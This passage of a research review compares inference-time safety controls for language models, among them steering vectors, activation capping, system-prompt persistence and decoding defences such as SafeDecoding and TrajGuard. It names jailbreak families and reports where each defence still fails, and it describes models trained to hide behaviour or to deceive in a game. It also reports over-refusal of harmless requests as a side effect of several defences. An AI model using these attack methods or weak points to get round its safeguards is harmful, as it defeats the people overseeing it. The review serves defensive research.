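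Gates can still make a large difference when a control has many vectors. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, built one vector for each of 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each principle k they averaged the activations for safe examples and for unsafe examples, and drew the vector from the unsafe average to the safe one. The gate compares the new prompt's distance from each average:

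g_k(x) = ‖h(x) − μ_k(safe)‖ − ‖h(x) − μ_k(unsafe)‖

A positive value means the prompt is closer to the unsafe average, so the control adds that principle's vector. It does this once, as the model finishes reading the prompt, and makes no further changes while the model writes its reasoning and answer.

In a test of 20 prompts, this gated version reduced unsafe outputs from 12 to 3 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while adding all 20 vectors to every prompt reduced them only to 11. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the gated version reduced them from 16 to 8 and the ungated version to 11. The test is very small, and it does not isolate the benefit of choosing the right vectors, because adding all 20 at the same strength steers the model more strongly overall. The researchers found that too much strength undoes much of the benefit.

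The gate also fired on harmless prompts. With steering, the score of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, a small reasoning model from Xiaomi, fell from 70.7% to 57.4% on grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers used the same settings with and without steering and always chose the most probable token, so a prompt that triggered no vectors should have received the same answer. The gate must therefore have fired on at least an eighth of the mathematics problems. The average score on three tests of general ability fell by 8.6 points for MiMo but only 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

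### Capping activations instead of adding to them

This kind of gate turns steering on or off, but applies the same amount to every prompt that triggers it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping, which also adjusts the amount. Capping acts on a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant.

Lu and colleagues found this direction by having models answer questions both normally and while playing each of up to 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for normal answers. Models far from the assistant end of this axis were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Jailbreaks and some ordinary conversations can push a model away from that end.

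Capping replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, a vector of length 1, and the projection h·v measures how far the activations lie along it. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a lower limit, τ, on this projection. Suppose τ = 2. If the projection is 0.5, then min(h·v − τ, 0) is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5v, which raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 3, the minimum is 0 and the activations don't change.

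To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses from each model, in and out of character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th best balanced safety and ability. That value is also close to the model's average for normal responses, so the cap probably adjusts many of them, though most of those adjustments should be small.

Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in the later part of each model. These settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that try to change the model's character. They caused no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

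This is a good result for such a simple control, but it leaves many failures. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these kinds of test, so the final figures may somewhat overstate the benefit. They did check the chosen settings on separate conversations by replaying the same user messages with capping on, and the models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation. But those were a handful of case studies, mostly with simulated users.

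Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, apply a similar idea to honesty. They train a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, and correct only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of its boundary, m. They compare two corrections. The target method moves every such token to the same point well inside the honest region. The mirror method reflects each token across the boundary, so that a projection p becomes 2m − p at the basic strength.

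The example below uses invented numbers to show how these corrections differ from ordinary steering. The boundary and the cap are both 2, the target is 4, and the fixed addition is 1.5.

| Projection before | Fixed addition | Capping | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The middle row matters most for ordinary prompts. A token just below the boundary may be harmless, but the target method moves it much further than the mirror method does. In Llama 3.3 70B, many tokens from ordinary tasks fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method changed them substantially and reduced the model's general ability. The mirror method preserved ability better because it barely moved those tokens. Herbster and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that the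 target method did not reduce its general ability.

Gating each token also limited repetition in long conversations. Adding a fixed vector to every token made the models repeat phrases and sentences from earlier turns more often, while the mirror method kept repetition close to the unsteered level. All three methods kept the models honest over the five turns tested.

### Tests on prompts from new sources

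Herbster and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that steering can carry over to new situations. They computed their honesty vector from just 50 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt also tells the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asks about the mistake.

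On MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, steering with the vector raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method. The mirror method may be more useful to developers because it did less damage to general ability. MASK is out-of-distribution because its prompts come from another source and aren't about admitting mistakes, but it shares an important feature with the training scenarios in that its prompts tell the model to deceive.

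Three other tests differed more from the training data. In the first, models played Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors must deceive the crewmates. None of the training scenarios involved several models or a game that rewards lying. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Some of the target method's larger gain may come from impostors simply playing worse, since the method also reduced Llama's general ability.

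The other two tests changed the model itself. Herbster and colleagues applied the original Llama's vector to versions that had received further training. Training one version on risky financial advice had lowered its honesty on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised that score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. In the other test, developers had trained models to hide a particular behaviour, and an automated investigator tried to uncover it. The investigator succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time with the honesty vector, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. So the honesty direction still worked after some changes to the weights, as well as after changes to the prompt.

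These are strong results for one trait. But Herbster and colleagues leave refusal to future work, so it is unknown whether their honesty vector makes jailbreaks easier, as some vectors did in the audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues.

*Chain of Risk* tests more directly whether gated steering still prevents harmful answers when the prompts change. The researchers built their 20 vectors and gates from seven public collections of prompts. They then tested the control on about 2,000 unused prompts from those collections and about 2,000 prompts from four collections they had not used to build it. The second test is out-of-distribution because its prompts come from different collections. The table shows how many final answers were unsafe before and after steering.

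| Model | Familiar sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 587 → 489 (−17%) | 425 → 342 (−20%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 360 → 203 (−44%) | 632 → 348 (−45%) |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 212 → 161 (−24%) | 314 → 163 (−48%) |

Steering worked at least as well on the new sources as on the familiar ones. On the new sources, it also reduced unsafe content in the models' written reasoning by 38% to 63%, so it did more than make the final answers sound safer. However, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still gave unsafe answers to about 17% of the new prompts after steering.

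The scoring can rate repetitive or off-topic text as safe because it contains nothing useful to an attacker, a weakness that affects other tests of steering too. In one variant, the researchers kept adding vectors during the first eight tokens of the output, and the 7-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate fell further than with their main method. When they read the outputs, they found that many were repetitive or off-topic. They rejected the variant, but a developer who looked only at the safety scores would have chosen it.

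These results are much more favourable than those of Goyal and Daumé, probably for at least two reasons. The vectors in *Chain of Risk* push towards safety, while those of Goyal and Daumé push towards compliance. The seven familiar collections also included jailbreaks, so the gates had examples of disguised requests to learn from. The new sources contained similar material, all in English and filtered in the same way as the old ones. A shift to another language or to a long conversation could be harder.

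Goyal and Daumé point out that a control tuned on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. None of the tests of capping, honesty steering or the 20 principles included an adaptive attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed.

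## System prompts in long, conflicting and hostile conversations

Steering can act on every token a model processes, whereas a system prompt is text at the start of the conversation and affects a later answer only if the model still uses it. Developers train models to rank the system prompt's instructions above the user's, but nothing in the software enforces the ranking. People often compare it to privileges in computing, as Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note, but programmers build those privileges in directly, while a model learns the ranking from examples. A system prompt's influence therefore depends on the rest of the conversation, including its length and whether the user wants something different.

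### The share of attention

Language models carry information from one token to another through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, every attention head (a model has many) gives a weight to each token so far, and the weights add up to 1. The head then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If the system prompt takes up the first P tokens, its share of a head's attention at token t is

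π(t) = Σ a(t, i), summed over i = 1 to P

where a(t, i) is the weight that token t gives to token i. If attention were uniform, every token would get the weight 1/t, and the share would be P/t. A system prompt of 500 tokens would then fade quickly:

| Tokens in the conversation | Share of uniform attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 1% |

Real attention is far from uniform, and a head can give more weight to the system prompt. If it gave each of those 500 tokens 99 times the weight of any other token, the prompt would still receive half the attention at 50,000 tokens. The arithmetic explains why long conversations could weaken a system prompt, but measurements are needed to confirm the effect.

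### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of Llama 2 70B different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. To check one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. If the instruction was "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. They wrote 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

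Averaged over 200 conversations, the chatbot gradually stopped following its system prompt, drifting significantly within the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen and could only infer from the partner's messages. A user who writes in a consistent style might unintentionally pull a chatbot away from its instructions in the same way.

Li and colleagues then tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Uniform attention would have produced a smooth decline, so the conversation's growing length can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a model's own text stays close to what is already in the conversation, while the other speaker's text brings in new material that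 competes with the prompt. They support this with a proof about a simplified model. Their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occurred together.

### How a prompt's influence fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, looked for the prompt's influence in the activations themselves. The experiments put two different prompts before the same passage of human-written text. Since the passage is identical, any difference that remains between the activations must come from the prompts. After t tokens, this difference shrinks roughly as

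difference ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first few layers of trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a tenfold increase in length leaves about a quarter of the difference. The rate at which the difference faded hardly depended on how different the two prompts were. In Pythia-160m, a small research model, two unrelated sentences started further apart than two that differed by one word, but α was nearly the same (0.70 and 0.69, respectively).

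Xiang also proves that in a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. For trained models, this result applies only at lengths far beyond any in the experiments, so it doesn't predict how much influence a system prompt has left after an hour of chat. The theorem also doesn't cover models with linear attention, a less computationally demanding variant that some newer models use. The experiments covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and most prompts were only a sentence long.

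Xiang also tested whether the prompt's shrinking share of attention causes the fading. To cancel the dilution, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the text's length. In one of the last layers of Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. This supports dilution as a cause, at least in small models.

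But Xiang also warns against using attention weights to judge how much of the prompt's information gets through. Later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, and a head's attention to the prompt doesn't measure this indirect influence. Trained models also put a lot of weight on a few tokens, often the first one, that carry no information specific to the prompt. The attention share can therefore be low while the prompt still has influence, or high when it has little. Li and colleagues' curve for one head has both problems, so their measurements of what the chatbot wrote are better evidence of drift.

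A prompt's influence can also persist through the text the model writes. When Xiang let models write freely for 512 tokens, a simple classifier that saw only the latest stretch of text could identify which of two languages the prompt had used 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It couldn't recover the prompt's details, phrasing or genre. An instruction to reply in French may partly sustain itself in this way, because each French reply is an example for the next one. A pharmacy's rule about maximum doses isn't reinforced like this in a conversation about opening hours and delivery. Drift tests that use languages or styles could therefore understate drift from safety rules that seldom come up.

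### Newer models in long conversations

Models have improved a lot since Llama 2, but many still lose track of instructions. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep following constraints over 50-turn conversations, which are much longer than those in most earlier tests. In its *Everything* setting, most models fell below 60% accuracy by turn 50, though a few did better. These results measure how long models keep following constraints, but not whether they follow the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them.

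Forgetting may not be the only reason models break their constraints. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tests whether models break constraints they can still reproduce on demand. In its experiments, adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn, which doesn't look like steady forgetting. A developer who checks a chatbot by asking it to recite its rules could miss this failure.

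A good system prompt can still make a large difference to how a current model behaves in longer conversations, as Anthropic's chat product prompt did in the child-safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1. That prompt supports values that Anthropic had already trained into the model. A model may more easily stop following an arbitrary rule, such as a required format, because its training doesn't reinforce that rule.

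### When the user wants something else

Mu and colleagues studied conflicts between system prompts and users, using developers' real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish custom chatbots, and HuggingChat, a free chat service. On average, each prompt contained 5.1 guardrails, meaning rules specific enough for a grader to judge whether an answer broke them.

The researchers set aside 14 system prompts for testing and wrote 239 user messages, some of which complied with the prompts' rules and some of which conflicted with them. In one case, the system prompt restricts a chatbot to writing sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. The chatbot should decline, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Another 504 tests put 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, into the conversation before checking whether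 the model still followed its system prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample.

For training, they used 1,850 other system prompts, each with about five conflicting and five compatible user messages. They fine-tuned models first on good responses to these messages, mixed with other public data, and then on pairs of good and bad responses. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it isn't an inference-time control, but it makes system prompts work better. Guidance, in the last column, is a decoding method that doesn't change the weights. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. Each column has its own starting scores because the researchers evaluated the two methods separately.

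| Test | Before and after fine-tuning | Before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages, with and without conflict | 47.3 → 66.9 | 51.9 → 57.7 |
| Examples of unrelated tasks | 61.9 → 81.0 | 63.3 → 78.8 |
| Users who challenge a set of rules | 54.9 → 83.2 | 62.3 → 64.0 |
| Protecting an access code | 55.5 → 78.5 | 55.4 → 61.0 |
| Precise instructions without conflict | 66.2 → 83.8 | 66.6 → 77.2 |

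The gains from fine-tuning are large and cover several kinds of prompt, including tests that other researchers designed. The bad responses were essential, since training on good responses alone lowered the score on the tests with unrelated examples from 61.9% to 29.2%. The score rose well above 61.9% only after the second stage, which added the bad responses.

Guidance is short for classifier-free guidance, which researchers first developed for image generators. At each step the software computes the probability of the next token w twice, once with the full context c, which includes the system prompt, and once with a context c′ that leaves it out. It then exaggerates the difference:

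log p̂(w) = log p(w | c′) + γ [log p(w | c) − log p(w | c′)]

At γ = 1 this is ordinary decoding, and larger values strengthen the system prompt. Suppose a chatbot's next word is either "Sorry" or "Sure", with probabilities of 40% and 60% with the system prompt, and 10% and 90% without it. At γ = 2 the scores are 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "Sorry" and 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "Sure". Scaled to add up to 1, they become 80% and 20%, so the chance of a refusal doubles. Mu and colleagues also exclude tokens with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one, so that the method doesn't promote words that make no sense.

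Guidance needs no training, but it requires running the model twice and having access to the token probabilities. The table probably overstates its benefit slightly, because the researchers tried ten values of γ and the table shows the best result for each test. Even the best values added less than three points on the fine-tuned model.

The formula also suggests a limit in long conversations, because guidance only amplifies whatever effect the system prompt still has on the next token. If the prompt has stopped affecting that token, the two probabilities are equal and guidance has no effect at any value of γ.

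The fine-tuned model still gave the wrong kind of answer to a third of the written messages, and adding a list of banned words to the system prompt made those tests much harder. In a separate stress test, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 simple if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. Nobody tried to break the rules, and the conversations weren't long. Even so, the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, approached zero as the number of rules grew. Some of this drop may occur simply because more rules mean more chances to fail. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all 20 only 12% of the time.

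Unrelated examples did more damage when they were spread over separate turns of conversation than when they were all in one message, and more turns made things worse. Reasoning helped on these tests, where o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 81.5% and GPT-4o scored 54.6%. The two models scored about the same, 84.7% and 85.6%, on protecting an access code from users who try to override the system prompt. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model find the relevant instruction, and helps less with resolving a conflict once the model has found it. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones, though the distinction between finding an instruction and giving it priority may stay relevant for longer.

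### System prompts compared with steering

A system prompt stays in one place while the text after it grows, but a steering vector can act on every new token. In theory, steering should therefore hold up better in long contexts. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested this idea in *Constitutional Adapters*, mainly on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

They wrote two system prompts. One was a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with everything else. The other was a 7,700-token (approximately) abridgement of the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. They tried 20 versions of each and found no large differences. For comparison, they steered the model along a refusal direction at every token.

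They also trained two kinds of small add-on. The first is an adapter, which adds a correction to some of the model's weights while the original weights stay fixed. This stretches the definition of an inference-time control, but the company running the model can still switch the adapter on, or change its strength, for a single conversation. The second is a steering vector whose strength depends on the token:

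h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + b) v

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the expression inside it determines whether steering is applied and how much. w, b and v are learned in training.

Both add-ons learned from about 18,000 synthetic documents in which an AI gives advice or appears in a story and acts according to the constitution. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. Lowet and Kurzeja then trained matching add-ons on similar documents about careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted their effect. They call the result a difference object. The subtraction should remove changes caused only by the style of the synthetic text and keep those caused by the constitution.

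The table shows by how many percentage points each control reduced the attack success rate. The figures average the published results over four single-message jailbreaks and two attacks that adapt over several turns. The ranges cover the two kinds of add-on. Without any control, the single-message jailbreaks succeeded 35% of the time and the multi-turn attacks 97%.

| Control | Single-message jailbreaks | Multi-turn attacks |
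|---|---|---|
| Short safety prompt | 22 | 4 |
| Long constitution prompt | 23 | 2 |
| Refusal steering | 24 | 8 |
| Add-on trained on the constitution | 26–32 | 14–16 |
| Difference object | 23–31 | 30 |

On single messages, system prompts of a few sentences did about as well as steering. On the multi-turn attacks, they did almost nothing, while the constitution add-ons gained about 15 points and the difference objects about 30. About two thirds of these attacks still succeeded against a difference object. Results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On one of the two attacks, the steering version of the difference object gained 3.5, 14.3 or 28.2 points, depending on the run.

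The multi-turn results don't isolate the effect of length, because the attacker also reacts to the model's answers. To test length alone, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and a fixed jailbreak. With no filler, system prompts were competitive with steering. As the filler grew, they lost their advantage and eventually did worse than no system prompt. Refusal steering, the constitution add-ons and the difference objects kept working at every length.

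This is good evidence that distance can disable a system prompt in this model. But dilution alone doesn't explain why the model did worse than it would have with no system prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja also always put the system prompt before the filler. Testing it after the filler too would have shown whether the damage comes from the distance or from the total length. They used only one family of jailbreaks for this test, because filler changed the success of the others too much even when no control was in place.

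The more robust controls had larger side effects. At the strengths used in these tests, refusal steering and the difference objects raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, somewhat more than the system prompts did. The adapter version of the difference object also lowered the model's score on a coding test from about 46% to 25%, and the steering version lowered it to 38%. The system prompts lowered it by less than two points. A developer whose users mostly send short, ordinary requests might reasonably prefer the system prompt.

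Lowet and Kurzeja repeated the experiments on three other model families, none with more than 8 billion parameters, and found smaller and more variable effects. Three quarters of the attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, so Xiang's theorem doesn't cover it, and the system prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in models with ordinary attention. Large commercial models have also had much more training in following system prompts, so the ranking of controls in the table may not hold for them.

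### Repeating or moving the instruction

If an instruction has less influence the farther it is from the latest message, the obvious remedy is to repeat it closer to that message. If attention were uniform across tokens, repeating a 500-token system prompt every 5,000 tokens would keep its share of attention at 10%, however long the conversation became.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers told each model to play a student with ADHD and ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms came across, and the researchers measured how fast those ratings drifted.

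| Intervention | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Repeating the full description of the student | 35–38% |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| Correction written for the drift so far | 87% |

The ranges cover two schedules. The software stepped in either at fixed points in the conversation or only when the ratings had drifted past a threshold. Waiting for drift worked no better than the fixed schedule, which needs no monitoring. None of the methods eliminated drift.

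In the most effective method, a separate model read the latest messages and ratings and wrote a short instruction about what the student was overdoing or underdoing. The result is impressive but probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere, because the separate model saw scores on the same 18 questions that the researchers used to measure drift and could target its corrections at them. A developer using the method to maintain a safety rule would need an equally good measure of whether the model was still following the rule. Leins and colleagues also did not test whether a model keeps a rule when a user pushes against it, which is a different task from playing a character.

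Moving an instruction into the user's message can make a model more likely to follow it. Mu and colleagues placed the same precise instructions either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. GPT-4o followed all of them in 78.1% of cases when they were in the system prompt and in 84.3% when they were in the user's message. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 66.6% and 77.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did equally well with both placements, possibly because it had more training on system prompts.

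However, this test involved no conflict. Training ranks the system prompt above user messages, so an instruction placed in a user message may be easier for the user to overrule. The same concern applies to Leins and colleagues' reminders, which the software inserted as user messages labelled as coming from the system. A model that learns to obey that label may also obey a user who types it.

A company that runs the model itself can instead strengthen attention to the original prompt. Li and colleagues proposed one such method, split-softmax, and found that it balanced stability and general performance better than repeating the prompt or classifier-free guidance. Mu and colleagues later saw little improvement from it on their tests. Xiang's attention boost had more success with a simple instruction. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B did so throughout 31% of long outputs, and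 a moderate boost raised this to 94%. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with length.

Increasing a model's attention to the prompt can also make the model worse. Xiang's boosted models tended to echo the instruction in their answers, and stronger boosts made them noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Models can also apply system-prompt text where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chat assistants that store facts about a user and add them to the system prompt in later conversations. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on tests of whether a model used irrelevant facts in an answer, and 97% on tests of whether the user's stored beliefs made it too agreeable. The researchers had searched for cases that cause these failures, so the rates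 don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. Still, strengthening the whole system prompt would strengthen these stored facts along with the safety rules.

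## Controls that change how the next word is chosen

Classifier-free guidance changes token probabilities to strengthen the system prompt's effect, but other decoding controls don't depend on that prompt. Some adjust the probabilities using a second, safer model, some set the first word of the answer, and some check the answer as the model writes it and intervene if it becomes harmful.

### Reweighting tokens with a safer model

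In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed that even when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most likely first token, "Sorry" and similar tokens remain among the top candidates. SafeDecoding raises the probability of these refusal tokens using an expert, a copy of the model fine-tuned on refusals to only 36 harmful requests.

Both models read the user's prompt. At each of the first two steps, the software lists tokens that rank highly in both models and gives each one the score

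new score = base + α(expert − base)

where base and expert are the probabilities from the two models and α is 3. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and picks a token. From the third token on, the original model continues alone. Using the expert for the whole answer would make the chatbot much less helpful, because it also refuses harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of following instructions, the expert scored 3.46, compared with 6.63 for SafeDecoding and 6.70 for the original model.

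In the invented example below, a jailbreak has led the original model to assign probability 0.6 to a token that begins a compliant answer and 0.3 to one that begins a refusal. The example includes only these two tokens and sets negative scores to zero before rescaling.

| Expert's reaction to the prompt | Expert: comply, refuse | New score: comply, refuse | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises it as harmful | 0.10, 0.80 | −0.90, 1.80 | 100% |
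| Barely recognises it | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.60 | 57% |
| Same as the original model | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.30 | 33% |

In the first row, refusal becomes certain. On an unfamiliar prompt that the expert barely responds to, the chance of refusal falls to 57%. If the expert is no better than the original model, the formula changes nothing, however large α is, so the control generalises to new prompts only as far as the expert does.

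Thirty-six requests were enough for some models. On Vicuna 7B, an early open chatbot with weak safety training, Xu and colleagues reduced the success rate of one jailbreak from 100% to 4% and that of another, DeepInception, from 100% to 0%. Results were much worse on Dolphin, a model whose developer had removed its safety training. Plain harmful requests still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 90%, and DeepInception succeeded every time.

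Later comparisons found similar gaps in models that did have safety training. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered safely 31.0% of the time without a defence and 32.7% with SafeDecoding. On one attack, SafeDecoding lowered the share of safe answers from 93.8% to 67.5%. Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed these failures, because the model answered about 99% of those requests safely with or without SafeDecoding.

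### Forcing a safe opening

SafeDecoding can concentrate on the first two tokens because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Once a model has written "I cannot", it will probably refuse. Attackers exploit the same tendency by getting the model to start with "Sure".

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler control, D-STT, in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. It needs no second model. They collect a model's refusals to a small set of harmful requests and count how often each token comes first. The software then draws the first token of every answer from those counts, whatever the prompt, and the model writes the rest as usual. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the token was always "I", which can also begin a helpful answer such as "I can help with that".

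The table gives attack success rates from their comparison, in percent. DeepInception and ReNeLLM both hide the request inside another scenario.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B: no defence | SafeDecoding | D-STT | Qwen2.5-7B: no defence | SafeDecoding | D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model not to refuse | 88 | 10 | 6 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| Jailbreak templates (GPTFuzzer) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 40 | 4 |
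| Prompts refined by another model (PAIR) | 88 | 4 | 6 | 78 | 50 | 34 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 0 | 6 | 84 | 30 | 38 |
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 98 | 46 | 96 | 82 | 38 |

SafeDecoding's results depend heavily on the prompt and the model. On Vicuna, it stopped DeepInception completely but did almost nothing against ReNeLLM. On Gemma 2, it often produced an empty answer. D-STT was more consistent, but more than a third of the attacks in the last three rows still succeeded on Qwen. These rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which could count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. Gu and colleagues had two people read 50 responses per model that the search had counted as refusals, and they found no such answers.

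D-STT's effect on harmless requests also varied. On XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 12.0% to 20.8% for Gemma 2, but only from 2% to 4% for Qwen. Starting with "I" is also a problem when the user wants only code or structured data. Even after the researchers removed the introductory sentences, Qwen's score on a coding test fell from 72% to 63%, though its score on mathematics problems did not change.

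### When harm appears late in an answer

A control that acts on only the first one or two tokens can't respond to anything the model writes afterwards. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses, the model refused a harmful request and then agreed to it. An answer might also begin with a legitimate story or explanation, which gives no reason to refuse, and become dangerous several paragraphs later.

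Applying the adjustment to every token can reduce harmful responses, but it can also make responses that needed no correction much worse. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CARE* with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of an unsafe version of the model from those of the normal one. At full strength, it cut harmful responses by Qwen2.5-7B from 12.3% to 6.6%. But among responses that had needed no correction, the share that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's answers fell from 64.5% to almost zero.

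A better option is to monitor the answer and step in only when something goes wrong. SafeProbing, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, uses the model's own reaction to what it has written. (Despite the name, it reads token probabilities and not activations.) At randomly chosen steps, the software makes a copy of the partial answer, adds "Note that this is", and measures how readily a fine-tuned version of the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". The measure is the average

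L = −(1/n) Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability of each of the n tokens in that phrase. If L falls below 2, meaning that the tokens have a typical probability above about 14%, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise the original model continues, unaffected by the test.

SafeProbing produced safe responses 95.1% of the time on the seven jailbreaks, compared with 32.7% for SafeDecoding. It wrongly refused 18 of the safe XSTest questions on Qwen and 11 on Mistral 7B. Without the extra fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 on Mistral increased the safe share on three attacks from 70% to 93%, but also increased needless refusals from 2 to 51.

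The timing of checks also affects safety. On one attack against Qwen, checking 20% of the steps gave 96.0% safe responses, while a single check at the end gave 28.8%, close to the 26.7% with no defence. The signal is strongest just after the harmful text and fades as the answer continues. Checking only 5% of steps still gave 93.1%, probably because most harmful answers are long enough to be caught somewhere. If the software decided independently at each step whether to check, it would miss a harmful passage of 30 tokens 21% of the time at the 5% rate and about 0.1% of the time at the 20% rate. A short dangerous detail in a long harmless answer is therefore harder to catch than these averages suggest.

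### Watching the activations

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead monitors the model's activations at every token. Just after a model processes a jailbreak, its activations are often close to those for harmless prompts, as Goyal and Daumé also found. But Liu and colleagues found that the activations move towards those for harmful requests once the model starts writing concrete instructions, so monitoring the answer can catch jailbreaks that a check of the prompt misses.

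TrajGuard starts from the activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. For each new token, it calculates

risk = distance from harmless group − distance from harmful group

in eight layers, and smooths the result over recent tokens. This resembles the gate in *Chain of Risk*, but it runs throughout the answer. If the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the software pauses and asks a judge, by default the same model with a separate prompt, whether the text so far is safe. A "safe" verdict resets the risk score and lets the answer continue.

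Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10% on four models. One of the attacks spreads its request over several turns, and its success rate fell from 68–85% to 5–14%. This multi-turn result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack and no long, ordinary chats that gradually become harmful. The scoring was also lenient, because it counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores.

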